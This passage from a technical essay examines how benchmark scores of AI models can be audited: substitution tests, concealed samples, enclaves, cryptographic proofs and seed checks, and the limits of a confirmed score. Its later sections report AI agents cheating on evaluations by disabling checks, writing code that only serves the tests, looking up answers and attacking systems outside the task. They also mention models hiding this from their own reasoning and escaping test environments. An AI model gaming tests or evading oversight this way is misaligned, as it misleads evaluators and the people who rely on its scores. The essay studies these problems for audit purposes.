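Zhu and colleagues varied the share of substituted answers from none to all and averaged the detection rates. The average was 39% to 64% for 4-bit versions of three models, but only 5% to 13% for 8-bit versions. For hidden instructions meant to remove a model's safeguards, it was 86% to 90%. The test also flagged two commercial hosts of a small Llama model in 96% and 99% of trials. This shows that their outputs differed from the local copy's, but the cause could be the hosts' software rather than a cheaper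 model. The method hasn't been tested against a provider that knows how it works.

Honest hosts choose their own temperatures, penalties for repetition and default instructions, and all of these change the text. Mei, Tian and colleagues (October 2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate such choices from substitution. A changed setting makes all the answers slightly more or less typical of the model, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. For each answer they calculate

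z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

where sₜ measures how surprising the t-th token is to the claimed model, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of that surprise if the claimed model wrote the token. They first adjust the temperature so that the z values of the whole batch centre on zero, which absorbs most of the effect of settings. They then count the answers with z above 3. To set the threshold, they generate honest answers under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and allow at most 5% false alarms in each.

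Mei and colleagues of TokenRhythm Technologies tested this on 26 ordinary honest services and found a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9%. When they left penalties out of the list of plausible configurations, the test wrongly flagged the model developer's own service 27% of the time. In 79% to 99% of audits, the test still flagged a host that openly adds its own instructions. The table gives detection rates for 200 requests to a service that claims to run Qwen3.8-27B, with ordinary settings and answers of up to 400 tokens.

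| Model that supplied some of the answers | 5% of answers | 10% of answers | 25% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model of the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |

An audit of this kind costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes of computing. Mei and colleagues compared the methods on 10% substitutions. Under the same calibration, the rank-based test and model equality testing detected none of them.

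A score audit mainly needs to detect substitutions large enough to change the score. If two models score 20 points apart, replacing a random quarter of one model's answers with the other's moves the score by 5 points. When a quarter of the answers were replaced, the method detected the substitution at least 73% of the time in 15 of 16 settings. But these experiments replaced answers at random. In the worst case, every replacement turns a wrong answer into a right one, and replacing 5% of the answers is enough to move the score by 5 points. When 5% of the answers were replaced in the experiments, the median detection rate was about 55%.

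Substitution tests can't restore the risk limit, because they put the burden of proof on the auditor. Unlike in a risk-limiting audit, the default assumption is that the service is honest, so an inconclusive result leaves the service unflagged. A test that catches a given substitution 69% of the time misses it 31% of the time, which could lead the audit to confirm a wrong score. This added risk is far larger than the 5% from sampling.

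These tests also need a trusted copy of the claimed model. An auditor who has one can run the benchmark on it and doesn't need the developer's answers. The tests would still be useful afterwards to check that customers get the model that earned the score. If only the developer has the weights, an auditor can compare two batches of answers from the same service, one requested openly and one through ordinary customer accounts. A difference would suggest that the service treats auditors differently, but a match wouldn't show which model wrote either batch.

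### Control queries and concealed samples

Godinot and colleagues approach the problem without using the weights. They study fairness audits of systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor measures the gap between two groups' rates of "yes" decisions, and the provider passes if the gap is within a tolerance ε.

A provider that knows which queries count has to change very few answers. In an audit of 400 queries, with 200 from each group, one changed answer moves a group's rate by 1/200, or 0.005. Two changed answers can therefore hide a disparity of 0.01 above the tolerance. In general, the provider has to change at least

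m = (d − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up, where d is the true gap and n_min is the number of queries from the smaller group.

The auditor can include control queries, whose true answers they already know, for example from the provider's public service. If the provider has changed m of n answers and the auditor has k controls, the chance of catching at least one changed control is

P = 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ,

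where q is the chance that the provider can't tell a control from the other queries. With two changed answers in 400 and q at 0.8, five controls catch the manipulation 2% of the time and 50 controls catch it 18% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues therefore propose hiding the sample from the provider.

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a set of candidate queries, larger than the audit needs.
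2. The provider answers all of them and commits to the answers with a cryptographic digest, which would expose any later change.
3. The auditor draws a random sample and reads only those answers, using a technique called private information retrieval. The auditor sends an encrypted request, the provider's computer combines it with the whole table of answers, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. The provider doesn't learn which answers the auditor read, and the auditor doesn't learn the others.

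Retrieval adds little overhead. It took about 1 millisecond and 8 kilobytes of traffic with a 128-kilobyte table of answers, and 3.6 seconds and 2.4 megabytes with an 8-gigabyte table. These figures exclude preparation and answering the extra queries.

The provider now has to make changes across the whole candidate set, and allow for an unlucky sample. To pass with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to change

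m = (d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min)) × N_min

answers, where N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set. With 2,000 candidates in two equal groups, a sample of 400 and a 95% chance of passing, the formula gives 220 changes, compared with two when the provider knows the sample.

The guarantee is weaker than this comparison suggests. The theorem gives a number of changes that is sufficient to pass, but a provider might pass with fewer. Ten changes would bring the gap among the 2,000 candidates down to the tolerance, and a random sample would then pass up to about half the time. The chance of detection depends on the share changed, and ten in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400.

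In seven simulated audits on three datasets, the provider tried to hide half of its gap, and concealment roughly doubled the detection rate. With 50 controls, the rate rose from 20% to 36% for gender in a credit-card dataset, from 68% to 90% for race in a dataset on criminal reoffending, and from only 1.5% to 2.8% for language in a hate-speech dataset, where one group was very small. In all seven audits, the formula's safety margin was larger than the gap the provider was allowed to keep, so the simulated provider removed its whole gap instead of half. This accounts for the doubling.

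### What carries over to accuracy scores

One changed answer moves an accuracy score by 1/n, so hiding a shortfall of 0.01 in 400 answers takes four changes instead of two. Hiding a 5-point shortfall requires changing 5% of the answers, or 12 of the 235 items in the polling audit and 25 of all 500. If the developer can't recognize the controls, 59 controls would expose a change of that size with 95% probability, the same number of items that a comparison audit needs when it finds no mismatches.

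The detection formula also assumes that answers never vary between runs. If 10% of items flip between honest runs, 20 controls would produce at least one mismatch 88% of the time. The auditor would have to test whether the mismatches tend to favor the developer, as a comparison audit does with overstatements and understatements.

Control queries also require a trusted source of answers. An auditor with trusted answers to a random set of items could compare those answers directly with the developer's record and ignore the others. Ordinary customer accounts might provide such answers, but benchmark items are often public and may not resemble normal requests. So the auditor can't assume the service treats them like other queries, and q may be low.

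Fixing the answers before the draw carries over better. The developer would run all 500 items and publish a hash commitment to each answer before the auditor draws the sample. The answers would again form a fixed list, and the risk limit would hold for that list. The commitments are enough for this, but private retrieval would add secrecy, which helps if the auditor wants to reuse the same controls.

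This protection removes most of the savings from sampling, because the developer has to run every item. Sampling would still save money if people had to grade the answers or read long transcripts. Even with this protection, the developer could have produced the committed answers with a different model.

### Why a cleverer choice of items doesn't help

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, examine whether an auditor can compensate by choosing queries well. In their setting, a platform answers truthfully during the audit. Afterwards it can switch to any model of the same type that gives the same answers to the audited queries. They calculate how far the fairness gap could differ between two such models. If the models are flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, the greatest difference is

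2 − (a + b),

where a and b are the shares of the two groups that the auditor has queried. After querying 10% of each group, the auditor has narrowed the range only from 2 to 1.8. The formula depends on how many queries the auditor made in each group but not on which ones, so no strategy can beat random sampling.

An equivalent calculation applies to accuracy. Suppose an auditor has seen 235 of 500 answers, of which 188 were correct. If the model's other 265 answers can still change freely, its full score could be anywhere from 37.6% to 90.6%. A risk-limiting audit can draw a much stronger conclusion from the same 235 answers because it assumes that all 500 outcomes were fixed before the sample was drawn. The theorem doesn't contradict that conclusion, but shows how heavily it relies on this assumption.

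The 2024 paper's experiments used models for tabular data, not language models. Simple linear models left little room for manipulation on the two larger datasets. Decision trees and similar flexible models left almost the maximum room on two of the three datasets. Language models are far more flexible than linear ones, so the pessimistic result probably applies to them. Godinot and colleagues hope the result will persuade regulators to seek more than query access.

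Later work responds by giving the auditor information that the platform lacks. According to a 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues, Garcia Bourrée and co-authors showed in 2025 that prior knowledge of the right answers can expose manipulation, provided the platform doesn't know exactly what the auditor knows. The concealed-sample protocol relies on secret queries instead of secret knowledge. It makes falsified answers easier to detect during an audit, but it doesn't stop the platform from changing its model afterwards. In a benchmark audit, results from earlier models could serve as the prior knowledge. An unusual pattern of right and wrong answers would be a reason to investigate, but it would be weak evidence of manipulation if the new model is hard to predict.

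### The claim that query access supports

An auditor with only query access can still confirm a narrower claim, such as "this service, queried through this account between these dates, would score above 75% on a full re-run". The 5% risk limit applies if the service doesn't change during the audit and its answers don't depend on which questions are drawn. Fixing all the answers beforehand ensures both. The claim is useful to customers if they get the same service as the auditor, which the auditor can check from time to time through ordinary accounts. To show that the score belongs to a named model, the auditor needs evidence from outside the answers, such as access to the weights, hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof.

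## Tying the re-run to the model that earned the score

A developer can tie its answers to a named model in two steps. Before the audit, it commits to the model by publishing a hash of the weight file, much as it would for an item-level record. During the audit, it gives evidence that each answer came from those weights. The evidence can be the weights themselves, a signature from a chip, a cryptographic proof, or the random numbers used to generate the text.

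Unlike a substitution test, this puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the auditor can count any answer that lacks valid evidence as an overstatement.

### Running the weights on the auditor's machines

If the weights are public, the auditor downloads them, checks their hash against the developer's and runs the sampled items, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The auditor then doesn't have to trust the developer's servers. The method works for any model that fits on the auditor's machines and costs no more than ordinary inference.

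For a closed model, the developer could place a copy in escrow with a third party or load it onto a sealed machine that the auditor controls. It would have to publish the model's hash together with the score, because otherwise it could deposit a better model later. But the developer would have to trust someone else to guard its most valuable file, and many would probably refuse.

The same weights can also behave differently under different serving software. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) ran one 30-billion-parameter model under two widely used serving programs and found differences about as large as those from compressing the model's working memory to 8-bit numbers. So the developer should commit to the serving software and number format along with the weights.

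### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer that runs a program in encrypted memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. The chip signs a statement of what it loaded, called an attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the recipient of an attestation. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the hash of the loaded code must match an approved version, and the attestation must contain a random number that the recipient has just supplied, so that an old attestation can't be reused.

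*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to run benchmarks when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer wants to hide its weights, the auditor wants to hide the test items, and both use a rented machine that neither trusts. The design assumes that some attackers can intercept and change network traffic, and that others have physical or administrator access to the machine.

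1. The developer can first compress the model inside an enclave, which attests that the small version came from the large one.
2. The developer and the auditor check a second enclave's attestation, then send it the encrypted weights, test program and items. The enclave runs the benchmark and publishes the result, signed together with the hashes of the model, program and items.
3. Customers later send prompts to an enclave that holds the model. Each answer comes with an attestation linking it to the audited model and its score.

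Schnabl and colleagues tested this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4-bit numbers, and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model scored 51.4% on MMLU inside the enclave and 52.6% on similar processors outside it, a difference they attribute to random sampling. The uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a graphics processor (GPU). Most of that gap came from the compression and a shorter context, both required by the enclave's limited memory. An attested score for the compressed model would therefore be genuine, but more than 7 points below that of the uncompressed model, which the developer might want to sell.

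The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of ordinary processors without the enclave, which was $2.61. Running the 56 items of a clean comparison audit in the enclave, at 1,000 tokens per answer, would take about eight and a half hours and cost $3.25.

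Enclaves that include a GPU are much faster. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026) cites an overhead of about 20% on Nvidia's H100. But a developer that serves its model on other chips may not have this option. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that the approach doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic is researching confidential inference for Claude, mainly to protect customers' data and its own weights, and the same technology could in principle support an audit.

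The auditor still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken several enclave designs. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several manufacturers' chips, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. That would make the weights and test items less safe, because breaking any one of the enclaves could leak them.

### Cryptographic proofs of the answers

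A zkSNARK is a short proof that somebody carried out a computation correctly, and it can keep some inputs secret. In a benchmark audit, the secret input is the model's weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first end-to-end demonstration for model evaluations in general.

The developer converts the model into arithmetic constraints and runs the benchmark as usual. For each item, it then produces a proof that weights with a given hash turn this input into this output. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score. If the developer doesn't want to publish the individual outputs, a further proof can cover the scoring and reveal only the total.

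South and colleagues showed this on small image classifiers and a language model designed to replicate GPT-2. Proving each token was slow, so they proposed "predict, then prove", in which the developer answers immediately and supplies the proof later. This suits an audit because the auditor doesn't need the proof within seconds.

Proofs for large models were still very slow at that time. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts the time to prove a single forward pass (the computation behind one new token) of a 13-billion-parameter model at close to 15 minutes. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster.

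Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the first, FlashProve. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that FlashProve has proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100 and hides the weights. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as much GPU time as an ordinary server needs to read the same text.

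By default, FlashProve checks one token, the model's most likely next token after up to 1,024 tokens of text. That could be enough for a multiple-choice item if the model answers with a single letter. For a written solution, the developer would have to use an optional mode that checks every token by a looser rule. That rule leaves the developer some freedom to choose the words.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a whole reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same text through the model. On one GPU, proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. At that rate, proofs for the 56 items would take an hour and a half and cost about $3.60, and proofs for all 500 would cost $32. The proofs leak a little information about the weights, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the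 weights completely, so Solberg recommends the system only for open models. An auditor could run an open model without proofs, but the proofs would let readers check the auditor's work without running the model themselves.

Both systems produce proofs for a whole-number version of the model, because the rounding in ordinary arithmetic varies between runs. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number versions of two models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These differences are about a third of the 5-point tolerance in the worked example. A developer could avoid them by reporting the whole-number version's score.

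Song tries to prove the ordinary version by checking random parts of the computation and allowing for rounding. The default settings accept a reply if less than half the computation is wrong and less than half the tokens break the sampling rule. This is reasonable for catching a host that saves money by using a cheaper model, but far too loose for a benchmark, where changing one letter can make a wrong answer right. A threshold of 10% requires 2,073 checks per reply, compared with 315 at the default. Song has proved full replies only for small models.

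Agent benchmarks remain difficult for all of these systems. Solberg's longest proof covers 16,384 tokens, while CAISI allowed its agents a weighted total of 500,000 tokens per task. A proof that the model generated its text also doesn't establish that the tools returned the outputs shown in the transcript.

### Checking the original text with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues use a much cheaper kind of evidence, which needs no proofs or special hardware. When a model generates text, the software gives each possible next token a score ℓᵢ and adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T:

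zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ.

The software then picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, so anyone with the weights and the seed can work out which token the software should have picked.

Suppose that on a multiple-choice item, the model gives "A" a score of 2.0 and "B" a score of 1.5. At a temperature of 1, the software adds noise of 0.1 to A's score and 0.9 to B's. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the software must pick B. If the developer's transcript contains A, the discrepancy is 0.3, the difference between the two totals.

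The checker feeds the whole transcript through the model in one pass, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating it. It measures how far each of the developer's tokens falls below the expected one and averages these gaps. Honest transcripts have a few small gaps because of rounding, so the checker first measures their size on known honest runs. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

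In tests on models with up to 30 billion parameters, the method needed only 300 tokens to separate honest output almost perfectly from the output of a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. A subtler change, compressing only the working memory to 8 bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method adds no work for the developer, but the checker needs the weights, so for a closed model the checker would have to be the escrow holder or a program inside an enclave.

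An average over many tokens can miss a single changed letter, so an auditor would also need to look for individual large gaps. Karvonen and colleagues found that measures which emphasize rare large gaps were better at detecting occasional faults. Their other method compares compressed copies of the model's internal activity and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. But a benchmark audit has to show that the model wrote the answers, and this method can't, because a developer could take an answer from anywhere, run it through the named model and record the matching activity.

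A seed gives the transcript some of the permanence of a paper ballot, so the auditor can check the answers that produced the score instead of asking for new ones. Honest answers then no longer flip between runs. If 10% of items flip, a comparison audit takes about 260 draws, and checking the original transcripts brings the number back down to 59.

The claim is then about the original run, including any luck in it. A developer that chose its own seeds could run the benchmark ten times and publish the best run, and every transcript would pass. To prevent this, the seeds should come from a public dice roll held after the developer has committed to the weights and settings. A program could compute each seed from the public number, the item number and the trial number, so that the developer has only one valid run to report.

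The same precaution matters at temperature zero, where the noise drops out of the formula and an outsider with the weights can check a service without knowing any seeds. Without the precaution, a dishonest service could use the right model for temperature-zero requests and a worse one for everything else.

### Proving a random subset

Guo and colleagues reduce the work by asking for proofs of only a few answers. The server commits to a full-precision model in advance, and for each answer it commits to the scores used to choose the tokens. An auditor sends queries that look like ordinary ones, waits for the answers and only then asks for proofs. Each proof shows how far the committed scores are from those of the full-precision model. A few large differences are normal, but too many suggest that the server ran a different model or a compressed one.

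The number of queries depends on how often the server cheats and how often the check notices. Suppose the server cheats on 10% of queries, the check catches 1% of cheated answers, and it never flags an honest one. Each query then has a 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 chance of exposing the server. For a 95% chance of catching it at least once, the auditor needs

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000 queries.

The amount of computation the proofs need doesn't depend on the total number of queries the server handles, so it is negligible for a service with billions of queries a day.

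In practice, Guo and colleagues allow up to three flags among 3,000 queries a day, to protect honest servers from false alarms. The same cheating server then has only about a 35% chance of being caught on any given day, but it would almost certainly be caught within a month. They estimate fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 queries, a figure extrapolated from tests on only a few thousand.

In tests on models of up to 70 billion parameters, the method caught 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller substitute model and 1.3% to 10.3% from a version compressed to 8-bit numbers. Recording the scores slowed the server by 1% or less. The prototype ran the check in an enclave on an ordinary processor, so checking an audited query took 400 to 900 times as long as answering it, and the prototype also relies on a chip manufacturer.

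Two of their assumptions don't fit a benchmark audit. They assume that a cheating server wants to save money, and they exclude attacks that raise its computing costs. A developer trying to inflate a score would instead use a stronger, more expensive model for a few hundred items. They also assume that the server can't recognize the auditor's queries, but it can recognize published benchmark items. A server could answer billions of ordinary queries honestly and fake all 500 benchmark answers. The auditor therefore has to require proofs for a sample of the benchmark answers, chosen after the developer has committed to all of them.

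| Method | Whom or what the auditor must trust | Measured cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on the auditor's machines | Nobody at the developer | Ordinary inference | Limited only by the machines |
| Enclave, as tested by Schnabl and colleagues | Chip manufacturer | About 48 times GPU inference | 8 billion parameters, compressed |
| FlashProve | Cryptography and the proof software | 71 to 93 times the time to read the text | 400.7 billion parameters |
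| Sable | Cryptography and the proof software | 41 to 50 times the time to run the text through the model | 32 billion parameters |
| Shared seed, as tested by Karvonen and colleagues | Whoever holds the weights | One pass over the text | 30 billion parameters |
| Random proofs, as tested by Guo and colleagues | Chip manufacturer, in the prototype | Up to 1% on all queries, 400 to 900 times on audited ones | 70 billion parameters |

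### Splitting the risk limit

An audit with proofs can go wrong in two ways. It can accept answers that the named model didn't produce, or accept wrong grades on genuine answers. The auditor can split the 5% risk limit between the two.

In the worked example, the developer has run all 500 items with public seeds, committed to the answers and reported 400 correct. The claim that the score exceeds 75% is false only if at least 25 rows are overstated. If one team checks proofs and another regrades answers, each on its own random sample, the auditor divides both the 25 rows and the risk between the two checks.

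1. **The record is authentic.** The first team tests whether fewer than 10 answers are fake. If 10 or more are, the chance that 153 randomly drawn rows include none of them is at most 2.5%.
2. **The score is right.** The second team tests whether fewer than 16 genuine answers have been wrongly marked correct. If 16 or more have, the chance that 102 rows include none of them is at most 2.5%.

If both statements are true, at most 9 + 15 = 24 rows are overstated, and the claim holds. So if the claim is false, at least one statement is false, and the chance of wrongly confirming the claim is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%. These sample sizes assume that neither team finds a problem. Fuller and colleagues do something similar for elections, counting the chance of accepting a bad ballot manifest as part of the audit's overall risk.

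If all the answers are fixed before either draw, the auditor can test both statements at the full 5%, as with the claim to lead four rivals. That takes 129 proofs and 85 regraded answers.

The split is necessary if the service supplies answers during the audit. A developer could answer honestly at first and hope to pass by luck. If that went badly, it could start faking answers and hope the proof check missed them. The developer's chance of success could approach 10% if each test were allowed 5%, so allowing each 2.5% keeps the total within 5%.

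An audit needs the fewest rows when it checks the proof and the grade on the same rows. A row passes only if both are right, so 56 clean rows are enough at the full 5% risk limit, as in an ordinary comparison audit. An auditor should use this plan whenever the answers are fixed in advance and the developer can prove any row on request.

All of these figures hold only if a proof always exposes a fake answer. If the check catches only 42% of fakes, the lowest rate Guo and colleagues found for a substituted model, the first team needs about 365 rows instead of 153.

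### A faithful record of the wrong run

Bicakci points out that attestation doesn't certify that an evaluation was fair or scientifically correct. If CAISI had left out Z.ai's mathematics prompt, an enclave would still have signed GLM-5.2's lower scores. The developer can commit to the harness, prompts and items, as it can to the weights. This prevents later changes, but someone still has to judge whether the choices were sensible. That is harder when the items are secret, because the public sees only their hash.

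The audited model must also be the one that customers use. South and colleagues suggest that customers challenge the developer to prove that some of its answers came from the model with the same weight hash as in the benchmark. If 5% of customers' answers came from another model, 59 random challenges would have a 95% chance of including at least one such answer, for which the developer couldn't produce a proof. The third step of the enclave design provides this proof for every answer. Each new version of the model would need its own hash and audit.

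Even when the weights match, the product can differ from the one that earned the score. Claude Fable 5, for example, passes some tasks to an older model, so its developer would have to commit to both models and to the rule that decides which one answers.

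## What a confirmed score does not show

A score confirmed by an audit may still mislead a buyer, even if the developer can prove which model answered. A re-run repeats whatever was wrong with the original test. If the model memorized answers in training, it will produce them again, and a grader that accepted bad answers the first time will still accept them.

### Training on test items

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have completed only the initial training on large amounts of text. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and its reference answer, neither of which was in the input.

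Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from memory, including a typo. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9%. ERNIE scored 100% on HumanEval, and an auditor who re-ran any sample of the problems would probably confirm that score. If the problems it wrote out are counted as wrong, its score falls to 3.7%. Across 20 benchmarks, the same adjustment lowers ERNIE's average from 85.2% to 68.6% and moves it from first to last among the four models. The adjustment may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those problems anyway, but it also misses items that a model learned and didn't recite.

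Finished agents also show signs of leaks. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and its hidden tests check vocal ranges that aren't in the instructions. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges. According to an AI judge, its output while solving tasks normally included apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor.

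A developer can also inflate a score by training on material that resembles the test. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the changed versions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of these drops could be because the changed tasks are harder. Even developers who avoid the test items can end up choosing methods that suit a popular benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) compares this to overusing a validation set.

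### Looking up answers and exploiting the grader

An agent with internet access can look up the answer during the test and again in a re-run. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI searched the agency's old transcripts for this kind of cheating. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the model finds information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the grading program without doing the intended task.

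In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three AI reviewers read each transcript alongside the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. The reviewers rated their confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10, and the team kept cases that averaged at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating had apparently worked.

| Benchmark | What the models did | Category | Transcripts in which cheating produced the solution |
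|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Searched the web for answers and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that only served the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashed the server without using the intended security flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

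These rates are lower bounds, and they average over several models. The five cases of grader gaming that CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified were all in o4-mini's transcripts, so they add 1 point only to o4-mini's score.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that every model AISI tested on hacking tasks sometimes broke the rules, for example by attacking systems outside the task. AISI counted attempts to cheat whether or not they worked. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which takes them from AISI's chart. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and knows of no successful cheating in its published results. When asked, the models described their cheating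 as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it, so reviewers have to examine what a model did as well as what it wrote about it.

The rule for counting runs in which the model cheated can affect a score far more than sampling error does. METR (2026) estimated the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, 71 hours when those runs were left out, and more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

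An auditor can handle cheating by stating in the claim that a run with cheating counts as wrong. Reviewers then need to read transcripts only for the sampled items, and any cheating that the developer counted as success becomes an overstatement. The risk limit covers only the cheating that reviewers can detect. Removing the easiest opportunities to cheat also helps. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix.

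Transcripts may not be enough for an audit if a model can escape its test environment. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which models escaped and investigators found altered transcripts. An auditor of such models would also need logs from outside the environment.

### Defective items and graders

Tests that reject correct answers lower a score, and lenient tests raise it. Such defects were one reason OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. It had engineers examine 138 of the 500 items, chosen because o3 didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 items, which is 16% of the benchmark. The most common flaw was a test that required a particular implementation detail, such as a function name that isn't in the problem statement.

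The other reason was contamination, which can hide defects of this kind. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One needed a parameter that the problem didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning referred to the later software release that introduced it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or problem details for certain items. This shows that the models had been trained on some of the benchmark, but not how many points that added to each model's score.

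OpenAI's recommended replacement, SWE-bench Pro, had similar problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails only 19.7% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, at least 10 points of its score must come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that incomplete fixes pass. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

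Finding defects takes expert reviewers, but statistics can help them decide where to look. On a sound item, strong models usually do better than weak ones. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) flags items that break this pattern. On nine benchmarks, experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged items. The method can miss a defect that affects all models alike. Defects can also change rankings. The paper cites a revision of GSM8K that moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

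A random audit sample can show how common defective items are. If experts find none in 56 items drawn from 500, the auditor can rule out 25 or more defective items in the full set at a 5% risk limit, by the same arithmetic as a comparison audit. A sample of that size from SWE-bench Verified would contain about nine of the defective items that OpenAI found. The parties should agree before the draw how to treat defective items, because dropping only the ones that the model failed would raise its score.

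### Publishing only the favorable benchmarks

Suppose two models have the same average score over 20 benchmarks but typically differ by about 5 points on any one of them. If one developer publishes only its ten best comparisons, its model appears to lead by nearly 4 points, and all ten scores would still pass an audit.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, shows how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. According to DeepSeek's own data, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI ran the model's open weights on rented machines with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, so there was no sign of a false score or a faulty set-up.

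CAISI then compared models on nine benchmarks in five fields. It had committed to its overall suite in advance, so it couldn't choose benchmarks based on their results. Two were held out from the public. CAISI wrote one of them, PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite software in another programming language. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test that the ARC Prize Foundation controls.

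| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32%, estimated from a subset |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |

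Results on two more mathematics contests were close to those on OTIS-AIME. DeepSeek's model scored higher than Opus 4.6 or within about a point of it on science and mathematics, but 14 to 17 points lower on the last three benchmarks in the table.

CAISI combined the results using a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty, giving the five fields equal weight. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. A gap of 200 on this scale means three times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, and so was about eight months behind the frontier.

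The gap doesn't show that DeepSeek trained on test items or hid bad results. DeepSeek couldn't have reported PortBench, which isn't public, and its model may be better at mathematics than at hacking. Choosing the suite in advance doesn't make it neutral, since giving mathematics more weight would have narrowed the gap.

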